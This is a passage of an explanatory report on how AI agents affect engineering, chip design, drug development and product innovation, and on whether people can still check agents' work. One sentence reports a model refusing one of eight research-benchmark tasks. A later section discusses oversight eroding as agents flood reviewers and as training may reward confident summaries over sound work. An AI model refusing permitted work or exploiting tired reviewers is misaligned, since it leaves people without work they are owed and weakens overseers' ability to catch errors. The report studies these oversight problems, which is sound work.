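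That would make this kind of optimisation at least 2.4 times as fast. But the 14% was the best result for any block, and the gains on AMD's next flagship CPU were in single digits. AMD has put some of the changes into designs it recently sent for manufacture and is saving others for later versions. So its customers will probably notice somewhat better chips more than earlier release dates.

Work on a chip also continues after tape-out. According to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026), OpenAI had begun testing the chip in June and planned to use it for customers' queries later in the year. Manufacturing, testing and deployment together take much of a year, even for a company in a hurry that designed the chip for its own use.

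A much smaller project may be better evidence of who can now design a chip. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), one person directing a fleet of agents went from empty code repositories to tape-out in five weeks, working evenings and weekends with consumer AI products. The chip went to a shared manufacturing run, which makes small designs affordable. Each layer, from application to circuit, met a stated standard of verification. Earlier systems of this kind took expert teams years. However, the underlying research began 40 years ago and includes a theorem from 1990, so the five weeks went into implementing an idea the designer already understood extremely well.

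Most chip companies buy AI design tools from suppliers such as Synopsys and Cadence rather than build their own. These suppliers' products have for some time used machine learning to search for good layout settings, but an engineer still decides what to search for, as with older optimisation platforms in aerospace. In September, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) reported that Synopsys had gone further, with a new platform of seven specialised agents that work alongside customers' own models and agents. Synopsys aimed to make it generally available by the end of 2026, so most customers have had little time to find out how it affects their schedules.

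Cognichip, one of the newer suppliers promising larger gains, says its system can cut design time from months to days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*. Engineers would write the requirements and choose between finished designs. Cognichip's chief product officer does not want to turn designers into "a verification engine", so the system verifies its own work. If it does this well, it removes the most laborious part of chip design, but the customer may not discover any errors it misses until the factory makes the first chips.

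### A rocket engine and a telescope bracket

In mechanical engineering, the best example of software that largely designs a machine is Noyron, which is older than today's agents. Developed by the Dubai company LEAP 71, it turns the specification of a rocket engine into a complete shape ready for 3D printing. LEAP 71's engineers wrote physics, manufacturing limits and design rules into its code, so it is closer to the knowledge-based systems that aerospace companies have long used than to a language model, though it covers far more of the design than those systems do.

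In 2024, Noyron designed a small engine that burns kerosene and liquid oxygen and produces five kilonewtons of thrust, enough to hold up about 500 kilograms. LEAP 71 reported that manufacturing began less than two weeks after the final specification, and that this would normally take many months or even years. A German company printed the engine in a copper alloy. In June, the engine was fired at a test site in Westcott, England, and produced the expected thrust. In December, LEAP 71 fired a second engine, a less common type called an aerospike, whose exhaust flows along a central spike that is difficult to cool.

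The engineers did most of their work before and after those two weeks. They had already written their knowledge into Noyron as rules, and they chose the propellants and the thrust. People then had to print the engine, finish the metal, prepare the test stand and interpret the results. Writing the rules takes far longer than designing one engine, but the company can reuse them to design another engine of the same kind with little extra work. It has to write new rules for a new type of engine.

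Both engines ran for only seconds at a time. Before a launch company can use an engine, tests must show that it survives repeated full-length burns, works with its pumps and withstands the vibration of a launch. A faster designer can respond sooner when a test fails, but the tests themselves take just as long. The two-week figure therefore can't be used to estimate how soon such an engine could fly.

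NASA has used design software for simpler parts, and it describes more clearly how people and software divide the work. Ryan McClelland, an engineer at the Goddard Space Flight Center, uses commercial software to design brackets and supports. The engineer specifies where the part attaches, which loads it must bear and which space must stay free, for example for a beam of light. The software can produce a structure within an hour or two. A person then has to check it critically, because the software sometimes makes parts too thin. NASA reported in 2023 that it could have a prototype within a week, and that some parts weighed up to two-thirds less than conventional ones.

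One of these parts is a titanium support for EXCITE, a balloon-borne telescope that studies planets around other stars. In early 2023, NASA hoped to make a test flight as soon as that autumn, but the telescope flew in August 2024. The time needed to draw the support probably didn't contribute to the delay, so halving it again would not have made the telescope fly earlier.

The speed of larger projects depends even more on the steps after design. Schweidtmann and Demeyer think that design changes to a chemical plant that now take weeks could take hours. They expect checking to be the main limit on speed at first, and construction to be the main limit once checking gets faster. Engineers would then have a reason to focus on plants that are quicker to build, for instance from prefabricated modules. So far, their evidence for faster design is early pilot projects by Demeyer, for which they give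 no figures.

In an older measurement from manufacturing that did not involve agents, replacing drawings with a shared digital model cut the time from design to inspection by roughly three quarters. Some of the gains that companies hope to get from AI may therefore come from organizing their data, which they have to do before an agent can use it. This is consistent with the trial at GKN Aerospace, where the agent depended on someone first writing down steps that experienced engineers knew by heart.

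### A drug for scarred lungs

Rentosertib is one of the furthest-developed drugs for which AI helped find both the molecule and the protein it targets. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Existing drugs slow the disease but do not stop it, and patients often die within a few years of diagnosis.

Insilico began the project in 2019. Its software analysed biological data and scientific papers to rank possible targets, and the company chose TNIK, an enzyme involved in scarring. A second program proposed molecules that might block TNIK. Chemists made and tested fewer than 80 of them, and in February 2021 the company selected one for further development. Insilico reports that it took about 18 months to go from looking for a target to selecting the molecule. These programs did not plan their own work in a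 loop, so they were not agents in today's sense.

The drug then went through the usual clinical trials. The first volunteer received a very small dose in November 2021, and in January 2023 Insilico announced good results from its early safety trials. A phase 2a trial, which looks for early signs that a drug works in patients, began that summer at hospitals in China. The company released the first results in November 2024, and *Nature Medicine* published the full report in June 2025.

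Researchers randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo group or one of three groups taking different doses. After 12 weeks, they measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. It had risen by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients who took the highest daily dose all at once, and fallen by an average of 20 millilitres in the 17 patients on placebo.

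That result is encouraging, because lung capacity normally declines in this disease, but it is uncertain. The two groups' confidence intervals overlap, running from a gain of 11 millilitres to a gain of 186 for the treated group, and from a loss of 116 to a gain of 76 for the placebo group. The trial's main purpose was to assess safety. Adverse events were about as common in the lowest-dose group (72% of patients) as with placebo (71%), and somewhat more common at the two higher doses (83%). Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment. When the results appeared, Insilico still had to show in larger and longer trials that the drug works.

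### Why faster discovery shortens the whole only modestly

In 2010, Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published a widely used estimate of how long each stage of drug development takes. Their figures are old and come from large companies, but the order of the stages has not changed.

| Stage | Typical duration | Rentosertib |
|---|---|---|
| From target to selected molecule | 4.5 years | 1.5 years, including the search for a target |
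| Preclinical safety tests | 1 year | About 9 months |
| Phase 1 trials | 1.5 years | About 14 months |
| Phase 2 trials | 2.5 years | About 17 months to first phase 2a results |
| Phase 3 trials | 2.5 years | |
| Application and approval | 1.5 years | |

The typical stages of drug development add up to 13.5 years. Shortening the search for a molecule from 4.5 years to 1.5, as Insilico did, leaves 10.5 years and makes the whole process 1.29 times as fast. Finding the molecule instantly would make it 1.5 times as fast. Slightly different figures give a similar result. If a drug takes 12 years and AI cuts four of them to one, the process is 1.33 times as fast. Insilico puts conventional early discovery at two and a half to four years, which would make its saving even smaller.

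Three years would still matter a great deal to patients. But the table shows why Amdahl's law so quickly limits the effect of even a perfect discovery tool. Pulmonary fibrosis progresses slowly, so late-stage trials of new drugs commonly follow patients for a year. Software may help find suitable patients sooner or write the application for approval, but it cannot shorten a year of treatment.

Reducing failures in clinical trials could help more than speeding up discovery. Paul and colleagues estimated that 54% of drugs succeed in phase 1, 34% in phase 2 and 70% in phase 3, and that regulators approve 91% of those that pass all three. By these estimates, about 12% of drugs that enter trials are approved, so companies start trials of eight or nine drugs for each one that reaches patients. If AI doubled the phase 2 success rate alone, the same number of drugs entering trials would yield twice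 as many approvals, even if each drug still took 13.5 years to develop. This is the main reason the four-stage account of research could prove more optimistic than the table.

AI-discovered drugs have so far shown some sign of improvement in phase 1 trials and none in phase 2. Jayatunga and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group counted the results of AI-discovered molecules up to the end of 2023. In phase 1, 21 of 24 had succeeded, well above the historical rate. In phase 2, four of ten had succeeded, which is close to the historical rate, but with so few drugs the true rate could be anywhere between about 12% and 74%.

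If the gain in phase 1 lasted and nothing else changed, about 19% of drugs entering trials would reach patients instead of 12%. That assumption is generous, because phase 1 mostly tests whether people tolerate a drug. Software that is good at proposing molecules that people tolerate may only delay some failures until phase 2, when companies learn whether blocking the target helps patients. The answer depends on biology that nobody yet understands well enough to simulate.

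### The materials study that MIT disowned

In late 2024, one study seemed to provide what all these examples lack, a controlled measurement of how AI affects the development of physical products. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics doctoral student at MIT, described how a large American company had introduced an AI tool for discovering materials to 1,018 of its scientists. The company had supposedly given the tool to different teams at randomly chosen times, which would have allowed a fair comparison between scientists who had it and those still waiting.

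According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes using the new materials. The best scientists almost doubled their output, while the weakest third gained little. Newspapers and scientific journals covered the results. Two of MIT's best-known economists, David Autor and Daron Acemoglu, publicly praised the work, even though Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on growth was low.

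In January 2025, a computer scientist with experience in materials science took doubts about the paper to Autor and Acemoglu, who could not resolve them and alerted MIT. After an internal review, MIT announced in May that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper's removal from the website where it had appeared. It did not explain what it had found, citing student privacy rules. The paper's figures, including the 44%, therefore provide no evidence of AI's effect.

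Experts understandably believed the paper, which had a convincing design, a large sample and outcomes that extended to prototypes. The gains also shrank from one stage to the next, from 44% to 39% to 17%, as one would expect if testing and development limit how much a company can do with new ideas. But results that fit the theory can still be made up, and the company was anonymous, so readers could not ask it whether the experiment had taken place. The paper had not yet passed peer review, though reviewers might not have been able to check with the company either.

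Readers can only partly check the company reports on chips and engines. They have more evidence when a product exists. AMD would presumably object if OpenAI invented changes to its processors, the rocket engines were fired at an outside company's test site, and independent researchers can try to repeat rentosertib's results in another trial. The claimed time savings are much harder to check. LEAP 71's "many months, if not years" and OpenAI's "about a year" are the companies' own estimates of how long the work would otherwise have taken, and METR's first trial showed that experts can badly misjudge this even for their own work.

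Chip companies could measure the effect of agents better with little extra effort, because each project contains many separate blocks. They could randomly choose which blocks agents work on, record how long each block takes to pass verification, and later count the faults found in the manufactured chip. Drug companies would have to wait years for comparable results.

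## Can agents decide what is worth building?

An agent can draw a kettle handle in minutes, but someone still has to decide whether the company should make a lighter kettle. If only people can make that decision well, their judgement limits the pace of the work that follows. Oettl sees this in chip design, where AI has cut layout work from months to hours but choosing performance targets and architecture remains a bottleneck. Choosing the goal is also the main way people control the outcome. An engineer who has no time to study several hundred drawings can still decide what the kettle is for and which risks are acceptable. If an agent made those choices too, people would have to infer the goal from the finished design.

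Anthropic thinks progress could accelerate a great deal even if Claude never learned to choose good goals. People could concentrate on the few percent of the work that sets the direction, and each of them would direct far more of the remaining work. This fits Jones's model, in which the limit on progress rises steeply as people keep fewer of their tasks. But choosing takes longer when there are more options, and Anthropic's staff already have far more new ideas and tools than they can pursue.

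### Judgement within a research project

Anthropic still sees large gaps between Claude and people in choosing goals, but it has tested a smaller decision, choosing the next step in an investigation. It reviewed sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour. It showed several models the session up to that moment and asked each for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's choice was better. The judge preferred the choice of Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, 51% of the time, and that of Mythos Preview, the best of April 2026, 64% of the time.

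The choice of moments favours the models. In all 129 cases the researcher's step had turned out badly, so almost any sensible alternative could win. Anthropic acknowledges this, and it ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's step had been strong, where the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview wins 64% of the first kind of moment and 20% of the second, its suggestions would be better more often than not only if over two-thirds of a researcher's steps turned out badly, which seems unlikely. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because both models faced the same moments, but with only 129 of them, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points.

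Agents have done better when they could plan a whole project around a fixed goal. Anthropic gave a group of them an open safety problem, whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The measure was how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

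*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with human experts more systematically. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but measures only the last two. Its eight tasks come from AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist malicious prompts. The person or model being tested describes experiments in words, and a separate coding agent carries them out. Everyone uses the same agent, so programming skill makes little difference. Each attempt can use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours.

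The result is a ratio of computing time, so a model that needs 20 hours to reach a score the best expert reaches in 40 is twice as efficient. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts, including their pay. It refused one of the eight tasks, so its result comes from the other seven.

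Models have improved much faster at reaching a good result quickly than at reaching a better one. Their efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores, regardless of computing time, have doubled only every 14.6 months. They are also weak at judging whether an improvement is real. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether its result was due to chance.

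These tasks also come with a quick and reliable score, which product planners usually lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts'. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The experts had also known the scoring method and might have done worse without it.

None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature. Most tuned or combined known methods. However, the experts invented nothing either, so the test does not show that people are more original. It may not allow enough time for anyone to invent something.

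### Choosing between ideas

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a different test with a similar name, comes closer to testing whether models can choose goals. It showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Other researchers agreed with the experienced researchers on an estimated 77%. Almost all the models scored so close to 50% that they might have been guessing.

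Nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked, so the results show only how often the models agreed with researchers. The researchers' own first judgements had an estimated agreement of only 53%. This rose to 77% after Baig and colleagues had them discuss their disagreements, and then kept only pairs with a large difference in score and judgements that the researchers felt strongly about. The models therefore did poorly even where experts found the choice fairly clear. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. Choosing between such proposals is arguably closer to deciding what to work on, but the result comes from only 74 pairs.

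In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) report an experiment on product ideas at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. For one-day online workshops held between May and July 2024, they randomly assigned 791 employees to work alone or in pairs, with or without an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Participants received a real problem from their own part of the business, such as baby care or grooming, then wrote down five ideas, chose one and developed it into a detailed proposal. Experts who did not know who had used AI rated the proposals from 1 to 10.

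| Who wrote the proposal | Number of proposals | Average quality, compared with one person without AI | Share that reached the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 154 | | 5.8% |
| Two people | 115 | 6% higher (0.24 standard deviations) | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | 10% higher (0.37) | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 126 | 10% higher (0.39) | 15.0% |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Without AI, research and development staff tended to propose technical solutions, while commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones. Both groups proposed a more balanced mix when they had AI. Pairs with AI were the most likely to produce a top proposal, though their lead over pairs without AI could be due to chance.

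AI helped people produce ideas but not choose between them. Pairs without AI picked the best of their five ideas about half the time, while participants with AI did so about 37% of the time. A random choice would succeed 20% of the time. The ideas that AI users chose were still better on average, because all five of their ideas tended to be better. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's approval may make people less critical, or that people understand an idea less well when they did not develop it themselves.

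The experiment measured the quality of written proposals but did not track whether the company developed or sold any of them. Proposals written with AI were more than twice as long as those written without it, which might have impressed the experts, although longer proposals did not score higher among people without AI. Procter & Gamble gave money to the Harvard institute behind the research, and four of the 11 authors work for the company. The assistant was a chatbot from 2024, not an agent, and the company had already decided which problems to solve.

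### More output on a narrower range of topics

The proposals written with AI also resembled one another more than the others did. Something similar may be happening in science. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues, examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. They used a language model to identify about 311,000 that had used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations.

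Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by representing each paper as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew samples of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each sample to its farthest paper. This distance was typically 4.6% shorter for papers that used AI than for papers that didn't. The figure compares two kinds of paper, not science before and after AI, although Hao and colleagues describe it as AI shrinking the range of topics. Papers that cited the same AI-assisted paper also formed less of a connected new field, as they were 22% less likely to cite each other than papers that cited the same non-AI paper.

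The most likely reason is that AI works best where there is plenty of data. Topics with more data attracted more AI research, while funding and earlier popularity made little difference. Hao and colleagues could not establish that AI caused the narrowing, and most of their data is from before AI agents existed.

AI can also have the opposite effect if it supplies data where there was none. AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins whose shapes no one had worked out in the laboratory. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on these neglected proteins then rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins whose shapes were already known. So far they have found no such shift in early drug development.

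If product design narrowed as science seems to have done, companies would release more products, with less variety among them. Agents at every kettle maker would improve boiling time and weight, for which there are plenty of measurements, and few would study how people with one usable hand fill a kettle. A 4.6% loss in the productivity of the question stage would hardly matter by itself. In the four-stage account of research, doubling the productivity of the design stage would still make the whole process 1.91 times as productive despite it. The loss could become more serious over time, because a new kind of product gives later designers much more to build on than a slightly better kettle does.

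De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, explain why competitors might converge. Language models learn from much the same text, and later training pushes them further towards typical answers, so separate companies get similar suggestions. Prompting can partly fix this. Asking a model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a retired politician, makes its ideas more varied. So does telling it to revise them to be bolder and more distinct, although that instruction has almost no effect when given to people.

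### Which judgements still need people?

De Freitas and colleagues use what they call a human bottleneck framework, in which they identify what holds people back at each stage of innovation and then ask whether AI eases or worsens that problem. After a launch, for instance, a company may have more customer reviews than anyone can read. AI can summarise them, but someone then has to decide which complaints matter, and a summary of the most common ones may hide an early sign of something important.

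AI can make it harder to choose between ideas. It produces many more of them, and overloaded evaluators tend to favor familiar ones. It also writes fluently, which makes weak ideas look better. De Freitas and colleagues cite a field experiment in which evaluators made better decisions when an AI model only recommended whether to accept an idea. When the model also gave written reasons, the improvement disappeared because evaluators looked less closely at the ideas.

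They conclude that AI can relieve problems of information, volume and method. They want people to stay in charge of work that depends on having lived with a problem, understanding irrational customers, or being willing to hear bad news. They say this division reflects current abilities, but also that no foreseeable AI will remove the human constraints. The second claim goes further than their evidence, much of which concerns models that learned mainly from text. An agent that could watch videos of people pouring water might notice needs that nobody had put into words.

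For now, simulated customers are a poor substitute for real ones. In one experiment that De Freitas and colleagues describe, people bought less of a product as its price rose. When GPT-4 simulated the customers, they bought about as much or even more, apparently because the model treated a high price as a sign of a premium setting. Telling the model that the prices were part of an experiment made it more accurate. More detailed simulations of particular people were too rational. For example, they did not show the sunk cost fallacy, which might lead someone to keep a bad kettle because it had been expensive.

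Asking real customers does not fully solve the problem, because people cannot easily ask for something they have never seen. Few could have asked for a touchscreen phone in 2006. Customers may also be wrong about what they would like. Suppose buyers tell a kettle maker that they want a quieter kettle, and an agent designs an almost silent one. It meets the specification, but people at home forget that they switched it on, because they used to listen for the boil. Testing a prototype in real kitchens could reveal this, but would take weeks however fast the agent worked.

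A company in a hurry might skip that trial and let AI propose the ideas, screen them and test them on simulated customers. De Freitas and colleagues call this the automation trap. Each tool may be accurate on its own, but the company gradually loses touch with what customers actually do.

Customers may also start using agents to shop for them. These agents would follow the preferences their owners stated during setup, which may not match what the owners would choose in the shop or enjoy using. De Freitas and colleagues expect the mismatch to be greatest for new kinds of product. If the kettle maker's agent designed for shopping agents, the silent kettle could sell well. The company might then take the sales as proof that people liked it, until customers began returning it.

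## Can people still check designs they did not make?

Even when people choose the goal, someone has to check whether the agent's design meets it. Agents make this harder because they produce more work to check, people pay less attention to work that is usually right, and engineers who no longer design things themselves may lose the skill to recognise a bad design. Hiring more reviewers would reduce the load on each of them, but it would not help if none of them could recognise a flaw such as a weak handle joint.

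### Eight times the code in the same review time

Anthropic says its engineers now merge eight times as much code as before. If engineers do that without spending more time on review, each line gets one eighth of the review time it used to get. Similarly, an engineer who has four hours to approve 300 drawings has 48 seconds for each.

The number of flawed changes that get through review is

changes × share that are flawed × share of flaws that reviewers miss.

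Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's engineers propose 1,000 changes a month, that 10% are flawed, and that reviewers catch 80% of the flaws. Of the 100 flawed changes, 20 get through. The company then starts using agents, and the number of changes rises to 8,000 a month. Only 5% of these are flawed, but the reviewers are rushed and catch only 40% of the flaws, so 240 of the 400 flawed changes get through, 12 times as many as before. Although the agents' changes are flawed half as often as the engineers' were, the share of changes with an undetected flaw has risen from 2% to 3%.

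To get back to 20, the reviewers would have to catch 95% of the flaws, which is more than they caught when they had eight times as long. Better agents could also solve the problem. If only 0.25% of changes were flawed, there would be 20 flaws, and the company would be no worse off than at the start even without any review. The danger is greatest while agents are good enough for companies to use them heavily but still make mistakes fairly often.

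Nobody knows whether hurrying really halves the share of errors that reviewers catch, but people often seem to check agents' work lightly or not at all. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) that agents had written for popular software projects. Of these, 84% had no recorded review or were reviewed only by other agents. People probably checked more than the remaining 16%, because some maintainers may have looked at the code without leaving a comment.

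*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people. A quarter said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it, 45% read the code but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% skimmed it or ran it immediately. All but one had at some point accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, but most programmers have probably accepted buggy code from colleagues too. The more informative result is that careful readers reported subtle bugs in AI code less often.

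Keeping review time per change constant may not be enough either. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), human reviewers exchange 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on code written by people.

### Overlooking a machine's mistakes

More time does not help a reviewer who sees no reason to look closely. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result from it. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, such as an agent's recommendation of a kettle handle that is too thin. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. If the agent lists five risks but leaves out steam, the engineer may not look for others. One of the engineers at GKN Aerospace narrowly avoided this kind of error by remembering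 a correction that the agent's final check had not covered.

Göpfert and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as agents improve. As errors become rarer, people will probably check less, so each remaining error is less likely to be found. They also think engineers will be prone to accept wrong results because language models can make false statements convincingly.

The harm this can do is limited. In the invented example, reviewers at first missed one flaw in five, so if they stopped looking altogether they would miss five times as many. An agent that made less than a fifth as many mistakes per change would therefore still reduce the share of changes with an undetected flaw. This assumes that the remaining flaws are no more serious than the earlier ones, which might not be true if agents first stop making the obvious mistakes.

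Older experiments suggest that the bias can be very strong. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) describes work by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, in which people who used a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse than people without one. Those with the aid missed 55% of the events it failed to report and followed its wrong instructions almost every time.

More recent results are mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions for labelling data. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. But *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with members of the general public, and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted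 wrong advice. That experiment tested only errors of commission, not whether people notice problems that an AI system never mentions, which may matter more in design review.

People also seem to be more careful when the work is their own. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online participants for tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. An engineer who has to sign a drawing should therefore do better than those participants, at least if the company allows enough time to check it.

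Two experiments on code review suggest that people are, if anything, suspicious of code they believe came from AI. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short files. People had written all the code, but a label attributed some passages to an AI tool. Reviewers looked at a passage for up to 60% longer when it had the label, although the length of their eye movements suggested that they did not read it more thoroughly.

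*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) describes the other experiment, in which 111 master's students and 14 professionals chose between two AI-written fixes for each of four real security flaws. After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a person had written one of the two fixes and let them choose again. Some switched to the supposedly human fix, but most ignored the information.

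Suspicion is only useful if it helps people find faults, and neither experiment measured whether it does. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but did not count how many the reviewers found, and Iannone and colleagues recorded which fix people preferred. The catch rates of 80% and 40% in the example are therefore still guesses.

Studies of people writing code with AI give more direct evidence of misplaced trust, though they also disagree. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) summarises several. In one, with 47 participants, developers who used an early OpenAI model wrote less secure code on four of five tasks but rated their solutions as more secure. Another, with 58 people, found hardly any difference in security on a single task, and a third found that AI improved security on the harder of two problems. In a fourth, researchers rigged ChatGPT to recommend MD5, an outdated and insecure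 method for protecting data, and the 76 participants relied too much on ChatGPT despite warnings.

### Losing the practice that checking requires

Psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* explains how automation can undermine the people who supervise it. A machine takes over the routine work and leaves people to watch it and step in when it fails. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (Alenezi, 2026) summarises her argument that supervisors then need more skill, because the machine fails in unfamiliar situations. But supervisors also lose the routine work that gave them practice. A company may not notice the loss of skill for years if its first supervisors learned by doing the work themselves.

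A kettle designer who has worked out 50 handle joints can probably see when a new one looks weak, but a successor who has only approved an agent's joints may not. Designers have more time to catch a mistake than pilots or power station operators, who may have only seconds to react. A reviewer can ask a colleague, repeat the calculation or test a prototype until it breaks, but must first suspect that something is wrong.

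For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 developers who knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a package for running several operations at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

Developers who had used the chatbot scored 50% on average, and the others 67%, according to Anthropic. (In the paper, the difference is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points.) The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer needs most. Developers without the chatbot had run into more errors and had to solve them alone. The chatbot group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

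Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the chatbot users into six groups.

| How they used the chatbot | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
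| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The two people in the last row delegated as much of the writing as the four in the first and took less than five minutes longer, but learned far more. This suggests that people can delegate work and still understand it if they make the effort. But the groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions might have learned more anyway.

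The experiment lasted about an hour and concerned a new skill, so it does not show that experienced engineers lose skills they already have. It also used a chatbot rather than an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, since people would spend less time working out what to ask. The result is unfavorable to companies that sell AI tools, including Anthropic, where Tamkin works and Shen took part in a fellowship. Trials like this are also difficult to run. In two pilot studies, a quarter or more of the developers who were not supposed to use AI used it anyway.

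*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who had asked AI for help did worse once the AI was no longer available. People who found the puzzles difficult may have asked for help more often, so the help may not explain the whole difference.

Evidence from outside the laboratory also concerns slower learning rather than lost skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for practising competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025, looking for a pattern in their practice records that may indicate reliance on AI. Among most users, a stronger pattern went with slower improvement, but this was not the case among users linked to the teams for two major contests, the ICPC and the IOI. Among newer users who reached the ICPC, those who had shifted more towards the pattern did better than the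 others when working without AI. Probably some people use AI to practise more effectively while others use it to avoid practising, and contests without AI select the first group.

Companies could ask job applicants to find faults in a design without using AI. This would show whether an applicant can check an agent's work, but it would not keep that skill from fading over ten years of approving agents' drawings.

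### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) combines these problems into a broader argument that using AI agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise them ("oversight degrades the overseer"). Agents send so many approval requests that people stop reading them, and produce plans, messages and results faster than anyone can follow. People gradually lose track of what the agent is doing, and with less practice they become less able to judge it.

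Training could make this worse, because companies often use people's approvals and ratings to improve their models. If tired reviewers approve whatever has a confident summary, training will reward confident summaries, which make it even easier to approve work without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and do not show that it is already happening.

They propose six groups of remedies:

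- Adding friction at important moments, for example by having reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the agent's.
- Using attention sparingly. Software can do checks that need no judgement, and agents can present related changes together instead of asking about each one.
- Monitoring the quality of review, for instance by planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.
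- Training people to evaluate AI output, and having them regularly do some of the work without AI.
- Scheduling breaks, and rotating people between tasks.
- Choosing reviewers who know the subject and do not benefit from approval, and dropping targets that reward them for volume.

They acknowledge that monitoring is workplace surveillance and that a company could misuse the data to evaluate employees. Reviewers might also learn to satisfy the measure, for example by leaving a drawing open on the screen for ten minutes.

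Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, tested planted errors with 917 students in an introductory programming course. When an AI model wrote correct code for a student, the software usually replaced it with a version containing a small bug. Students more often fixed these bugs by editing the code themselves, whereas they tended to reword their request when the model had misunderstood it. But the students knew to expect mistakes, and automatic tests showed them when the code failed. They practised finding the cause of a known failure, which is easier than noticing a fault in a design that seems to work.

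Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to follow and authorise. They also doubt that people can adapt quickly enough while agents keep changing.

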